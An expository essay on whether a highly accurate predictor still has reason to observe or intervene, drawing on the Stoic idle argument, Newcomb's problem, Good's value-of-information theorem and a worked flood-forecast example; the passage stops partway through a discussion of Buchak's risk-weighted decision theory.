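# Why an accurate predictor might still observe outcomes or intervene on them

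## What an accurate predictor knows and what it can do with it

An accurate predictor is an agent whose forecasts are nearly always right. People who forecast tides and eclipses come close to this for a narrow range of events. Philosophers have imagined agents that can accurately predict a much wider range, such as the god Apollo in ancient disputes about fate and the being that foresees people's choices in a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969.

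Does such an agent have any reason to observe the events it has foreseen, or to intervene? Observing an event means learning from the event itself how it turns out or is turning out, and intervening means setting or changing something in the world from outside its usual causes. For example, someone who reads a thermometer observes the temperature of a room, and someone who opens a window to cool the room intervenes on it. These questions belong partly to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, and partly to the philosophy of foreknowledge.

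### Two arguments that foresight is idle

The argument against observing goes like this:

1. The only reason to observe an event is to learn how it turns out.
2. An agent that has forecast the event, and is right nearly always, has nothing worth learning about how it turns out.
3. So the agent has no reason to observe it.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a nearly certain agent has nothing worth learning. An agent that is nearly always right still has some chance of error, and how much that chance matters depends on how bad a mistake would be. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is roughly how much better an agent can expect to do by looking before it decides. The opening premise is also open to doubt, since people watch films whose endings they know.

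The argument against intervening is older:

1. The predictor has correctly foreseen that an event will happen.
2. If the predictor has correctly foreseen the event, it will happen whatever the predictor does.
3. There is no point in acting to secure or prevent something that will happen whatever one does.
4. So the predictor has no reason to act on the event.

A correct forecast comes true; that much follows from the meaning of "correct". The doubtful part is the phrase "whatever the predictor does".

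Cicero's *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum prints in Latin and English, discusses an argument of this form that philosophers of his time called the idle argument. In this argument, fate has already settled whether you will recover from an illness. If you will recover, you will do so whether or not you call a doctor. If you will not, the doctor cannot help. Either way, there is no point in calling one. Cicero noticed that the argument can be made without mentioning fate, since it is enough that the statement "You will recover from that illness" has been either true or false from all eternity. This version fits a predictor closely, because a correct forecast is a true statement about the future.

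The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus held that fate governs every event, but he rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. That Socrates will die on a given day is a simple fact, which holds whatever Socrates does. That Laius will have a son, Oedipus, is a complex fact, because it depends on Laius sleeping with a woman. Similarly, "Milo will wrestle at Olympia" requires that Milo have an opponent. A patient's recovery may likewise come about through the doctor, in which case fate includes calling the doctor as well as the cure. *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that "if I don't seek treatment, I will die" can be true of someone even when past causes have already determined that they will recover.

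This reply does not seem to me to depend on any special Stoic doctrine, since even a reader who doubts fate can accept that "it will happen" does not entail "it will happen whatever I do". It leaves a practical gap, though, because a predictor can foresee a recovery without knowing whether it depends on the doctor. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) finds many of the ancient commentator Alexander's attacks on the Stoics unconvincing, but defends his version of the idle argument as an effective objection to them.

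### Credence, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who wrongly concludes that he should not study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, but he overlooks that studying raises the probability of passing.

Decision theory makes the mistake visible with two quantities. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that it comes about if the agent does the act. Suppose that passing is worth 10 to the student, that failing is worth 0 and that studying costs him 2. His credence that he will pass is 0.9 if he studies and 0.4 if he does not.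 Then:

- Studying: 0.9 × (10 − 2) + 0.1 × (0 − 2) = 7
- Not studying: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

Whether he passes or fails, he does better by 2 if he has not studied. Not studying still leaves him worse off overall because it makes him less likely to pass. A friend who knows his habits might correctly forecast that he will pass, and the forecast might be correct only because he is going to study.

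The student's reason to study is instrumental because it comes from what studying brings about. Other things have final value, which means they are valuable for their own sake. Most people go to the dentist to look after their teeth, but they have dinner with an old friend because they value the friend's company. Utilities can include both kinds of value, so they can assign watching an event value beyond what the watcher learns from it.

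### What a forecast leaves open

A predictor's error rate, *e*, is the probability that a given forecast is wrong. It is small for a nearly perfect predictor and zero for one that is rightly certain. This difference is easy to overlook in ordinary speech. A driver who has made the same commute for twenty years is almost sure she will arrive safely, but she still wears a seat belt in case she doesn't. The difference also affects how an agent responds to evidence. Under the standard rule for revising beliefs, an agent whose credence in an outcome is exactly 1 will keep that credence whatever it observes, while an agent at 0.999 can still change its mind.

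Even knowing an outcome would not make it inevitable. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines knowing that he will sleep through an important meeting. He could still get up, and if he did, he would not have known that he was going to miss it.

A forecast also differs from knowledge of effects, which is knowledge of what would happen if someone did a given act, whether or not anyone will do it. A parent may know that a child will leave the spinach without knowing what the child would do if the spinach came with cheese. Choosing requires knowledge of effects. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that someone weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if he performed each possible act. A predictor's forecast covers its own acts too, but only the ones it will perform. How much it could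 gain by acting differently depends on the value of control, which is the expected utility of being able to set a variable minus that of leaving it alone.

Predictors can also differ in how they get their forecasts. A football fan may infer tonight's result from the form of the two teams, or hear it afterwards from a friend who was at the match. The result is one of the causes of the friend's report, but not of the fan's inference. Gallow calls knowledge of a future event "foreknowledge" only if the event itself causes that knowledge, as if the friend's report had arrived before the match. His belief that it will snow in Toronto next winter is knowledge of the future, but he does not count it as foreknowledge. As a source of foreknowledge, he imagines an oracle that reliably perceives the future as ordinary people perceive the present. The oracle could be a time traveller or a prophetic dream.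 He adds that someone who thinks foreknowledge is impossible can still accept that it might be rational to take the possibility seriously.

According to Cicero, the ancient sceptic Carneades thought that even a god would have to infer the future from its causes. He held that Apollo could foretell only events whose causes already made them necessary, and so could not have foretold that Oedipus would kill his father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a seismologist who predicts next year's earthquake from the present strain on California's faults. The source of a forecast matters to an agent that might intervene. If the agent infers an event from present causes and then changes one of them, it has to redo the inference. An agent that could observe the event itself in advance would not, because what it saw would already reflect whatever it went on to do.

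### Newcomb's problem

Studying makes a student more likely to pass, and it is also a good sign that the student will pass. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when an act is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't help produce it. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. Nozick introduced it to philosophers in his 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts that he returned to it in 1974 and 1993.

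An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all of this.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
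|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory is the view that an act should be judged by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Its adherents weight each outcome by their credence in it given the act. If the error rate is 1 per cent for either forecast and utility is measured in dollars, taking one box has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and taking both has an expected utility of 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected utility at any error rate below 49.95 per cent.

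Causal decision theory is the view that an act should be judged by what it would cause. When the agent chooses, the million is already either in the box or not, and the choice cannot change that. If *p* is the agent's credence that the million is there, taking one box has an expected utility of 1,000,000*p*, and taking both has 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, which is 1,000 higher for every value of *p*.

Evidential and causal theorists can use the same formula. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they differ in how they divide up the possible states of the world. Evidential theorists require states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, while causal theorists require states that are causally independent of them. Readers of Scientific American (1974) had already objected to the argument for taking both boxes on the grounds that whether the million is in the box is not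 probabilistically independent of the choice. A causal theorist can accept this but deny that it matters, because causal theorists require only causal independence.

The main case for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. *Two-boxing is irrational* takes that side, with a predictor it describes as "(nearly) infallible". Causal theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can agree that an agent should become disposed to take one box before the predictor makes its forecast, and still hold that taking both is the rational act once the boxes are in place. Some philosophers think a perfectly reliable predictor would make taking one box rational, since the agent would in effect be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sides with Howard Sobel against them, because an agent who takes one box is certain to get the million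 but would still have got $1,000 more by taking both. The *Newcomb's problem* page on Kris Yotam's wiki reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0 per cent chose both boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one.

A predictor that foresees its own acts can be in the agent's position. Its choices may be evidence about events they don't cause, and whether that evidence gives it a reason to act depends on which decision theory is right.

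### The flood forecast

A simpler case avoids that dispute. A forecaster predicts no flood in a river town, with error rate *e*, so the probability of a flood is *e*. A flood causes a loss of 1,000 units if nobody has evacuated. Evacuation prevents that loss but causes a loss of 50 units whether or not a flood comes. The forecaster can observe the river before deciding, or intervene by ordering the evacuation.

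Ordering people out of the town neither affects whether it floods nor provides evidence that it will, so causal and evidential decision theory treat the order alike. In Chrysippus's terms, the flood is a simple fact for the forecaster, while the loss is a complex one that depends on whether people are still in the town.

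## What observation is worth to an agent that is almost certain

The forecaster in the river town is nearly sure of her prediction that no flood will come. Whether she should look at the river anyway depends on the value of information, which is the gain in expected utility from looking before deciding. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that this value is never negative if the observation is free, and that it is positive only if some possible result would change what the agent does. A positive value can still be too small to make looking worthwhile.

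### Good's theorem

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells it with a racehorse called Eclipse. One estimate of Eclipse's chances considers only that the champion jockey will ride him, while a fuller estimate also considers everything else the bettor knows about the race. Ayer was criticising the view that a probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence. On that view both estimates are correct, so Ayer asked why anyone would rather base a bet on the fuller one.

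Good replied that the better-informed bettor can expect to win more. His proof concerns a Bayesian agent, meaning one that maximises expected utility and updates by conditionalization. When such an agent learns a result, its new credence in a hypothesis equals its earlier credence in that hypothesis given that result.

Suppose the agent must choose one of several acts, A₁, A₂ and so on. Exactly one of the hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true, and act Aⱼ has utility uᵢⱼ if Hᵢ is the true one. Before choosing, the agent can make a free observation, which will have exactly one of the results E₁, E₂ and so on. The proof then takes four steps:

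1. If the agent decides at once, it picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ.
2. That figure can be split up by result. Let g(j, k) stand for Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ | Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ, the part of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result would be Eₖ. Adding these parts over all the results gives the whole, so deciding at once has an expected utility of maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k).
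3. If the agent looks first and sees Eₖ, it picks the act that maximises Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ)uᵢⱼ. Before looking, it has to weight that amount by P(Eₖ), its credence that it will see Eₖ. Bayes's theorem makes P(Eₖ)P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equal to P(Hᵢ)P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), so the weighted amount is maxⱼ g(j, k). Looking first therefore has an expected utility of Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k).
4. Let A* be the act the agent would pick at once. A* remains available after every result, so the best act after a given result is at least as good as A*. Each term in the sum for looking first is therefore at least as large as the matching term for A*, and so is the total.

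The totals are equal if A* remains best, or tied for best, after every possible result. If even one possible result would make another act better than A*, looking first has the higher expected utility.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare looking before choosing to setting taxes State by State. Suppose the US government wants to maximise the nation's total after-tax income and has a menu of tax regimes. It could impose one regime everywhere or give each State the regime that is best for that State. The State-by-State scheme does at least as well as any uniform scheme in every State, so it does at least as well overall. Looking first similarly lets an agent tailor its act to each result.

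The theorem is about expectations, so a particular observation can still leave the agent worse off. Ahmed and Salow give the example of a tip on a horse, which can mislead a bettor who listens to it and leave them poorer than one who didn't. They also say that "free" must cover time and missed opportunities as well as money. The theorem further assumes that the observation doesn't affect anything on which the success of the acts depends, and that the agent expects to update and choose as a Bayesian afterwards. Philosophers have described cases in which such assumptions fail and observing does harm, although Wheeler, a philosopher at the Frankfurt School, reports the Bayesian lore that these cases merely involve a hidden cost of learning.

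Ayer had asked about evidence the agent already has, while Good's proof concerns evidence it could gather. According to Torsell, Good replied that consulting one's records is itself an observation, and one that takes almost no effort. So a forecaster has the same kind of reason to check old river readings on file as to take a new one at the river.

Real observations are often less definite than the proof assumes. Someone who glimpses the river through fog may become a little more worried without learning any definite fact. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for updating on uncertain evidence of this kind, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's result to agents who follow it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, showed that the theorem needs hardly any assumption about how the evidence arrives. The agent only has to trust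 the coming change in its beliefs, so that its present credence equals the average of the credences it might end up with.

### Ramsey, Hosiasson and Savage

Several people had reached the result before Good, who made no great claim to originality. Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who had spent the academic year 1929–30 in Cambridge, published a version in the journal *Mind* in 1931. She asked why we prefer a probability based on more information, and answered by comparing two people who make the same series of bets with different amounts of information.

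Torsell explains her argument with coloured coins. Suppose 40 per cent of the coins in a bag are red and land heads 80 per cent of the time, and the rest are blue and land heads 30 per cent of the time. A coin drawn at random has an even chance of landing heads, so a bettor who stakes one unit at even odds without seeing the colour has an expected gain of zero, whichever side she backs. If she sees the colour first, she can back heads on red coins, with an expected gain of 0.6, and tails on blue coins, with an expected gain of 0.4. On average she gains 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 units per flip.

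Hosiasson first argued that the informed bettor will actually win at least as much, provided that events happen as often as their probabilities suggest. This did not satisfy her, because she saw no necessary connection between probabilities and frequencies. Her second argument compares expected gains instead. It resembles Good's theorem in this respect, but covers only one kind of repeated bet rather than any decision. Torsell finds it hard to explain why frequencies still play a role in this argument, since the mathematics works without them.

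The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved the theorem even earlier, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that a journal published after his death as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Leonard Savage proved it independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the book whose decision theory Good used.

Ramsey's proof uses a graph that helps with the case of a nearly certain agent. The horizontal axis is the agent's credence in some proposition, and the height of the curve at each credence is the expected utility of the best act for an agent with that credence. Ramsey showed that this curve sags like a hanging rope. An observation moves the agent's credence up or down, with the average of the possible new credences equal to the old one. The expected utility of observing before acting therefore lies on a straight line between two points on the curve. Because the curve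 sags, this line is above it, and the gap between them at the agent's current credence is the value of the observation.

Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust its acts smoothly, so his curve bends everywhere and any relevant evidence has some value. If the agent has only a few acts to choose from, the curve is made of straight pieces that meet at corners, and an observation is worth nothing if every possible result leaves the agent on the same straight piece. Skyrms notes that an observation is also worth nothing if the agent is already certain of the result.

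### A perfect look at the river

Let *c* be the cost of evacuating the town, 50 units, and *L* the loss from a flood if people stay, 1,000 units. The probability of a flood is still the forecaster's error rate, *e*.

If she doesn't look, staying put has an expected loss of *eL* and evacuating costs *c*. She picks whichever is smaller, so her expected loss is min(*eL*, *c*). Now suppose that she can get perfect information. In the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, an engineering course on decisions, an expert's information counts as perfect if it is always correct, as a clairvoyant's would be. For the forecaster this would be a reading that always reveals whether a flood is coming, early enough for people to leave. She would evacuate only when a flood was on its way, which happens with probability *e*, so her expected loss would be *ec*. The reading is worth the difference:

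value of perfect information = min(*eL*, *c*) − *ec*

At *e* = 0.01, this comes to 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 units. No other observation of the river could be worth more, because a forecaster with a perfect reading could ignore anything else she might have learnt.

| Loss from a flood | Error rate | Best act without looking | Value of a perfect look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | Either | 47.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | Stay | 9.5 |
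| 1,000 | 0.001 | Stay | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | Stay | 0.00095 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 | Evacuate | 49.99995 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001 | Stay | about 1 |

In the ordinary town, the value of looking shrinks in proportion to the error rate. At one error in a million, it is less than a thousandth of a unit, so the forecaster should stay at home if looking requires a cold walk to the riverbank. The argument that an accurate predictor has no reason to observe is nearly right about her, and it is exactly right at *e* = 0, when the clairvoyant could tell her nothing new.

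In the fifth row, by contrast, a chemical works has been built beside the river, so a flood would cause a loss of a billion units unless everyone leaves. The forecaster is still wrong only once in a million times, but the expected loss from staying is now 1,000 units, far more than the 50 units lost by evacuating. She therefore always evacuates, even though she is almost sure that no flood will come. A perfect reading would let her cancel nearly all of those evacuations, so it is worth almost 50 units.

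The value of looking depends on how the error rate compares with *c*/*L*, the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. In the ordinary town *c*/*L* is 0.05, and in the town with the chemical works it is 0.00000005. When the error rate is well below *c*/*L*, the forecaster takes no precautions, and looking is worth little because it would only catch a rare flood. When the error rate is above *c*/*L*, she takes the precaution every time, and looking lets her skip it when no flood is coming. Looking is worth most when the two are equal, because she is then at the corner of Ramsey's curve, where she is indifferent between taking the precaution and skipping it.

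An error rate of one in a million therefore doesn't show by itself that an agent can stop looking. Looking also takes no more effort when the stakes are higher; for example, the walk to the river takes about the same effort in either town.

### A gauge that is sometimes wrong

Perfect readings are rare. Suppose the forecaster in the ordinary town has a gauge that misses 5 per cent of floods and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other occasions.

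A flood follows 1,000 of every 100,000 forecasts of "no flood" at *e* = 0.01. The gauge gives an alarm before 950 of those floods, but it also gives 4,950 false alarms. Since 950 of its 5,900 alarms are genuine, an alarm raises the probability of a flood from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent at which evacuating becomes worthwhile, so the forecaster should evacuate. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to about 0.05 per cent and she should stay.

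If she follows the gauge, she expects to lose 0.059 × 50 = 2.95 units to evacuations and 0.01 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 0.5 units to missed floods. Her expected loss falls from 10 units to 3.45, so the gauge is worth 6.55 units, about two-thirds as much as a perfect reading.

If the forecaster is instead ten times more accurate, with *e* = 0.001, there are 100 floods in 100,000 forecasts, and the gauge gives 95 genuine alarms and 4,995 false ones. An alarm now makes a flood almost nineteen times as likely, but that raises the probability only to about 1.9 per cent, which is too low to justify evacuating. She would stay whatever the gauge showed, so the gauge is worth nothing to her.

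The gauge can change the forecaster's decision only if her error rate is above about 0.0028. An alarm is 19 times as likely before a flood as at other times, so it multiplies the odds of a flood by 19. Evacuation is worthwhile once the odds reach 1 to 19, so the odds before the alarm must be higher than 1 to 361, which is a probability of 1/362.

Ahmed and Salow's example of a racing tip works the same way. A bettor can stake a dollar at even odds on a horse called Red Rum, so he expects to gain from betting only if he thinks the horse is more likely than not to win. If a tip would raise his credence from 0.1 to 0.4, he would learn something from it but still not bet.

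In the town with the chemical works, the gauge also fails, but here it fails because a reassuring reading is not reassuring enough. With *e* at one in a million, the forecaster evacuates by default, so only a reassuring reading could change her decision. When the gauge gives no alarm, the probability of a flood falls to about 5.3 in 100 million, just above the threshold of 5 in 100 million, so she still evacuates. The gauge is therefore worthless, although a perfect reading would be worth almost 50 units. A gauge that erred 1 per cent of the time each way would be worth about 39.5 units, so a modest improvement in an instrument can greatly increase its value near a threshold.

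Observations that are worthless individually can also be valuable together. Suppose the forecaster in the ordinary town, at *e* = 0.001, has a second 5 per cent gauge whose errors are independent of the first's. If both gauges give an alarm, the probability of a flood rises to about 27 per cent and she should evacuate. The pair is worth about 0.73 units, although either gauge alone is worth nothing. An agent would be making a mistake here if it stopped looking because no single observation would change its mind.

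All of this depends on the forecaster having only two acts. Suppose instead that she chooses what share *x* of the town's sandbags to lay out, and that her loss is 1,000 × *x*² if no flood comes and 1,000 × (1 − *x*)² if one does. Her best share equals the probability of a flood, so any evidence that changes that probability also changes her act. This is the smooth case Ramsey had in mind. At *e* = 0.001, a single 5 per cent gauge now has a small positive value of about 0.017 units.

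### How a predictor knows its error rate

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows her own error rate. Usually she would have to learn it, and the obvious way is to compare her forecasts with what happens.

Suppose she has checked *n* forecasts and found no errors. If her true error rate is *e* and errors are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so the upper bound on her error rate is about 3/*n*.

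Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound. It doesn't strictly mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the error rate is lower. But an agent that started by treating every error rate as equally likely would, after *n* clean checks, have a credence of 0.95 that its rate was below about 3/*n*, and a credence of 1/(*n* + 2) that its next forecast would be wrong.

An agent therefore needs about three million observed outcomes without an error to support a claim that it errs less than once in a million forecasts. At one forecast a day, that would take more than 8,000 years. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million outcomes.

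In the ordinary town, the forecaster needs an error rate below 5 in 100 to be justified in leaving people in their homes, and 59 clean checks will bring the upper bound below that. In the town with the chemical works, she needs an error rate below 5 in 100 million, which takes about 60 million clean checks. In general, she needs about 3*L*/*c* clean checks. The higher the stakes, the longer she has to watch before her record could justify skipping both the precaution and the look.

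Astronomers are extremely confident in their eclipse forecasts without having watched three million eclipses, because the forecasts follow from a theory of motion that people have tested on planets, moons, comets and spacecraft. A good theory lets evidence about many kinds of event support a forecast about one kind. Observation is still necessary, since those tests were observations too. The forecaster may also have misapplied the theory or mistyped a number, and the forecaster's track record is often the best evidence about errors of that sort.

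The forecasts in the record also have to resemble the ones that matter. Suppose one day in a thousand is stormy and the forecaster makes mistakes only on stormy days. Three million checks without an error would include only about 3,000 stormy days, so the upper bound on her error rate for those days would be about one in a thousand. She could truthfully claim an overall error rate below one in a million and still deserve much less trust on stormy days, when people most want her forecast.

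A model that fits the river can also become outdated, for example when a developer paves over a meadow or a farmer upstream blocks a ditch. Suppose such a change has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each day, and a forecaster with an outdated model is wrong about one "no flood" forecast in ten. She starts with an error rate of one in a million and then stops looking. After a year, there is about a 3.6 per cent chance that her model is out of date, and her error rate for the next forecast has risen to about 0.0036. A perfect look at the river was worth 0.00095 units at the start and is now worth 3.4. The 5 per cent gauge was useless at the start and is now worth about 0.7.

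An agent that stops observing because it is accurate may not stay accurate for long. How often it should check depends on how fast conditions change and how much effort a check takes. It might need to check a river in a wilderness only every few years, but one below a building site every week. A predictor that understood every possible change upstream could forecast the effects of each, but it would still need to find out which had happened.

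### Chaos and the cost of computing

For some systems, even a perfect model in unchanging conditions is not enough. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider an intelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but still has to obey the laws of physics. They are responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that would be uncertain of nothing because it knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it.

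They reply that many systems are chaotic, which means that uncertainty about them grows exponentially with time. If the forecaster's initial error is δ and it doubles every day, then after *t* days it is δ × 2ᵗ. If she can tolerate an error of Δ, her forecast is good for log₂(Δ/δ) days. Instruments ten times as precise would add about 3.3 days to that, and a thousand times as precise about 10. This is why Heninger and Johnson write that reducing the initial uncertainty to forecast further ahead brings only logarithmic returns.

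Heninger and Johnson's standard example is weather. They say large simulations of the atmosphere are fairly reliable for a few days, but after about 10 days do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better simulations can extend that limit somewhat but, they argue, cannot remove it, because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can amplify that uncertainty until it affects things people can see.

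The limit is on how far ahead a predictor can see, so forecasts for tomorrow can still be highly accurate. But they are accurate only because somebody measured the atmosphere today. If errors double daily, a forecaster who takes new readings every morning starts each day with a small error. If she relies instead on excellent readings from a month ago, her original error has grown by a factor of about a billion. In a chaotic system, an agent that is almost certain about the near future has to keep observing to remain so certain.

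Heninger and Johnson note that forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system when they can't predict its particular motions, so they can know how many floods a town should expect in a century without knowing which years they will come. In some chaotic systems, the statistics also change unpredictably.

Sometimes a forecast is possible but takes more work than it is worth. A spectator who wanted to know the winner of a 100-metre race could model the runners' muscles, their shoes and the wind, or she could wait ten seconds. The forecast is worth the extra work only if she can use the answer before the race ends, such as by placing a bet. The flood forecaster does need to know early, because people have to leave the town before the water arrives. But she may be able to find out by phoning someone who lives half a day upstream, which could be easier and more reliable than modelling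 every field in the valley.

Predicting people may take an especially large amount of computation. Heninger and Johnson explain that a modeller simulating a brain would like to describe each neuron with a few variables. If the neuron itself behaves chaotically, a few variables may not be enough, and the modeller would have to simulate its proteins, and perhaps its atoms. They cite evidence that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some circumstances, but they regard how much this matters in a whole brain as an open question. If it matters a lot, watching what a person does next will often take fewer resources than predicting it.

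### Which other agents to watch

People and other agents raise a further problem, because what one does is often a clue to what another is doing out of sight. Xu's mathematical study *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (January 2026) measures the value of observing something separately from the value of drawing the right conclusions from it.

Xu's main example is a driver considering moving into the lane on her left. A truck in that lane may be hiding a car on its far side. If the truck brakes, it opens a gap she could use, but trucks often brake because a car is cutting in front of them. In Xu's example, the truck brakes 10 per cent of the time, and a hidden car cuts in 15 per cent of the time overall but 60 per cent of the time when the truck is braking. Staying in lane has a loss of 0. Changing lanes has a loss of −1 (a gain) if the truck is braking and no car is cutting in, and a loss of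 1 otherwise.

A driver who doesn't look at the truck stays in her lane and loses nothing. If she looks and sees the truck braking, but still thinks the chance of a hidden car is 15 per cent, she expects to gain 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7 by changing lanes, so she does. In fact the chance of a hidden car is 60 per cent, and her expected loss is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Since the truck brakes a tenth of the time, she loses 0.02 on average by looking without updating. If she does update, she stays in her lane and loses nothing.

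Xu calls what this driver does "perception without prediction" and stresses that its value can be negative. This doesn't conflict with Good's theorem, because the driver hasn't conditionalised on what she saw. Xu proves that the combined value of observing and predicting correctly from the observation is never negative, and that it equals the ordinary value of information if losses depend only on the unobserved facts and the act. In the truck example the combined value is zero, because a driver who understands why the truck is braking acts as she would have without looking. Learning directly whether the hidden car was there would be worth 0.04 to her, since she could then take the gap when it was safe.

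The study also connects these values with Claude Shannon's theory of information. With one particular measure of loss, the value of observing something and predicting from it equals its entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is. But entropy is a poor guide for an agent with practical stakes, because it doesn't measure how much depends on the outcome. In the ordinary town, a flood with a probability of 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, and a perfect look at the river was worth 9.5 units. In the town with the chemical works, a flood with a probability of one in a million has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits, yet a perfect look was worth almost 50 units.

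Xu proposes that a driver who can't watch every car at once start with the car whose observation would reduce her expected loss the most, then keep choosing the one that would reduce it most given what she has already seen. The value of watching a car therefore depends on which cars she has already watched. If two cars always brake together, watching either may be very useful, but once she has watched one, she gains nothing by watching the other. She can work out the order before she looks at anything if she knows how the cars' movements are related and what is at stake. An agent that forecasts well can use its knowledge in this way to predict where its own forecasts are most likely to fail.

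Choosing observations one at a time can miss sources that are valuable only in combination. At an error rate of 0.001, each of the two flood gauges is worth nothing by itself, so a forecaster who chose this way would first consult any third source with even a trivial value. If she had time for only two sources, she would miss the pair of gauges, which together are worth 0.73 units. To be sure of finding the best combination, she would have to compare whole sets of observations, and the number of possible sets doubles with each added source.

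## When free information makes an agent worse off

A gauge too inaccurate to change the flood forecaster's mind was worth nothing to her, but its value never fell below zero. Good's theorem guarantees this only while its premises hold:

- The agent knows in advance that looking will teach her exactly one of several results, no two of which could be true together.
- She ranks her options by expected utility both before and after she looks, and she updates by conditionalization.
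- She would value the outcome of each act just as much after looking as before.
- Looking neither changes nor indicates anything on which the success of her acts depends, including what other people do.

The driver who saw a truck brake and failed to update on it did worse because of her own mistake. In the cases below, the agent makes no such mistake but can still expect to do worse if she observes free information.

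### A glance at an unmarked clock

Ahmed and Salow describe a clock with a single hand and no numerals. The hand can point in any of sixty directions, which we can number 0 to 59. A glance locates it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. If it is at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. These two results can both be true at once, but Good's proof applies only when the possible results are mutually exclusive.

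Now suppose someone offers you two bets, each costing 60 cents. One pays $1 if the hand is at an odd number, and the other pays $1 if it is at an even number. Without looking, you expect to lose 10 cents on either bet, so you refuse both. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions you can't rule out are even. The bet on "even" now seems worth about 67 cents, so you buy it and lose your 60 cents. The same thing happens wherever the hand is, because odd and even numbers alternate. You can work this out before you look, so you should be willing to pay almost 60 cents to keep your eyes shut.

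You can't avoid the problem by noticing that you have started to favour "even" and betting on "odd" instead. If you could tell exactly what the glance had taught you, you could work out exactly where the hand was, and a glance isn't precise enough for that. Ahmed and Salow add that an agent can act rationally on a belief without knowing that it has the belief. Their example is Chrysippus's dog, which reaches a point where three paths meet, smells that its quarry took neither of the first two, and runs down the third.

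The example depends on how blurred the glance is. If your credence were 0.8 for the true position and 0.1 for each neighbour, you would buy the winning bet. The problem arises only when your credence for each neighbour is above 0.25. Ahmed and Salow reply that nobody who advises looking first intends the advice to depend on how eyesight works. A forecaster with instruments seems able to avoid the difficulty more easily, since the possible printouts of a numerical gauge are mutually exclusive.

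### Giving extra weight to the worst case

Ahmed and Salow's other counterexample drops expected utility. It uses a set of lotteries from the economist Maurice Allais, which Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, present with 100 tickets and modest prizes:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
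| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is safe, but prefer D to C because neither C nor D is safe. This combination is inconsistent with expected utility theory, however someone values money, because A differs from B only on tickets 1 to 11, and C differs from D in the same way on the same tickets.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a decision theory that permits it. One way to calculate an expected utility is to start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's theory first puts each of these probabilities through a function *r*, which represents the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², for example, an even chance of an improvement counts for only a quarter of it. For an agent with this attitude who values each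 dollar equally:

- A is worth 1,000.
- B is worth 0 + 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 = 990.1.

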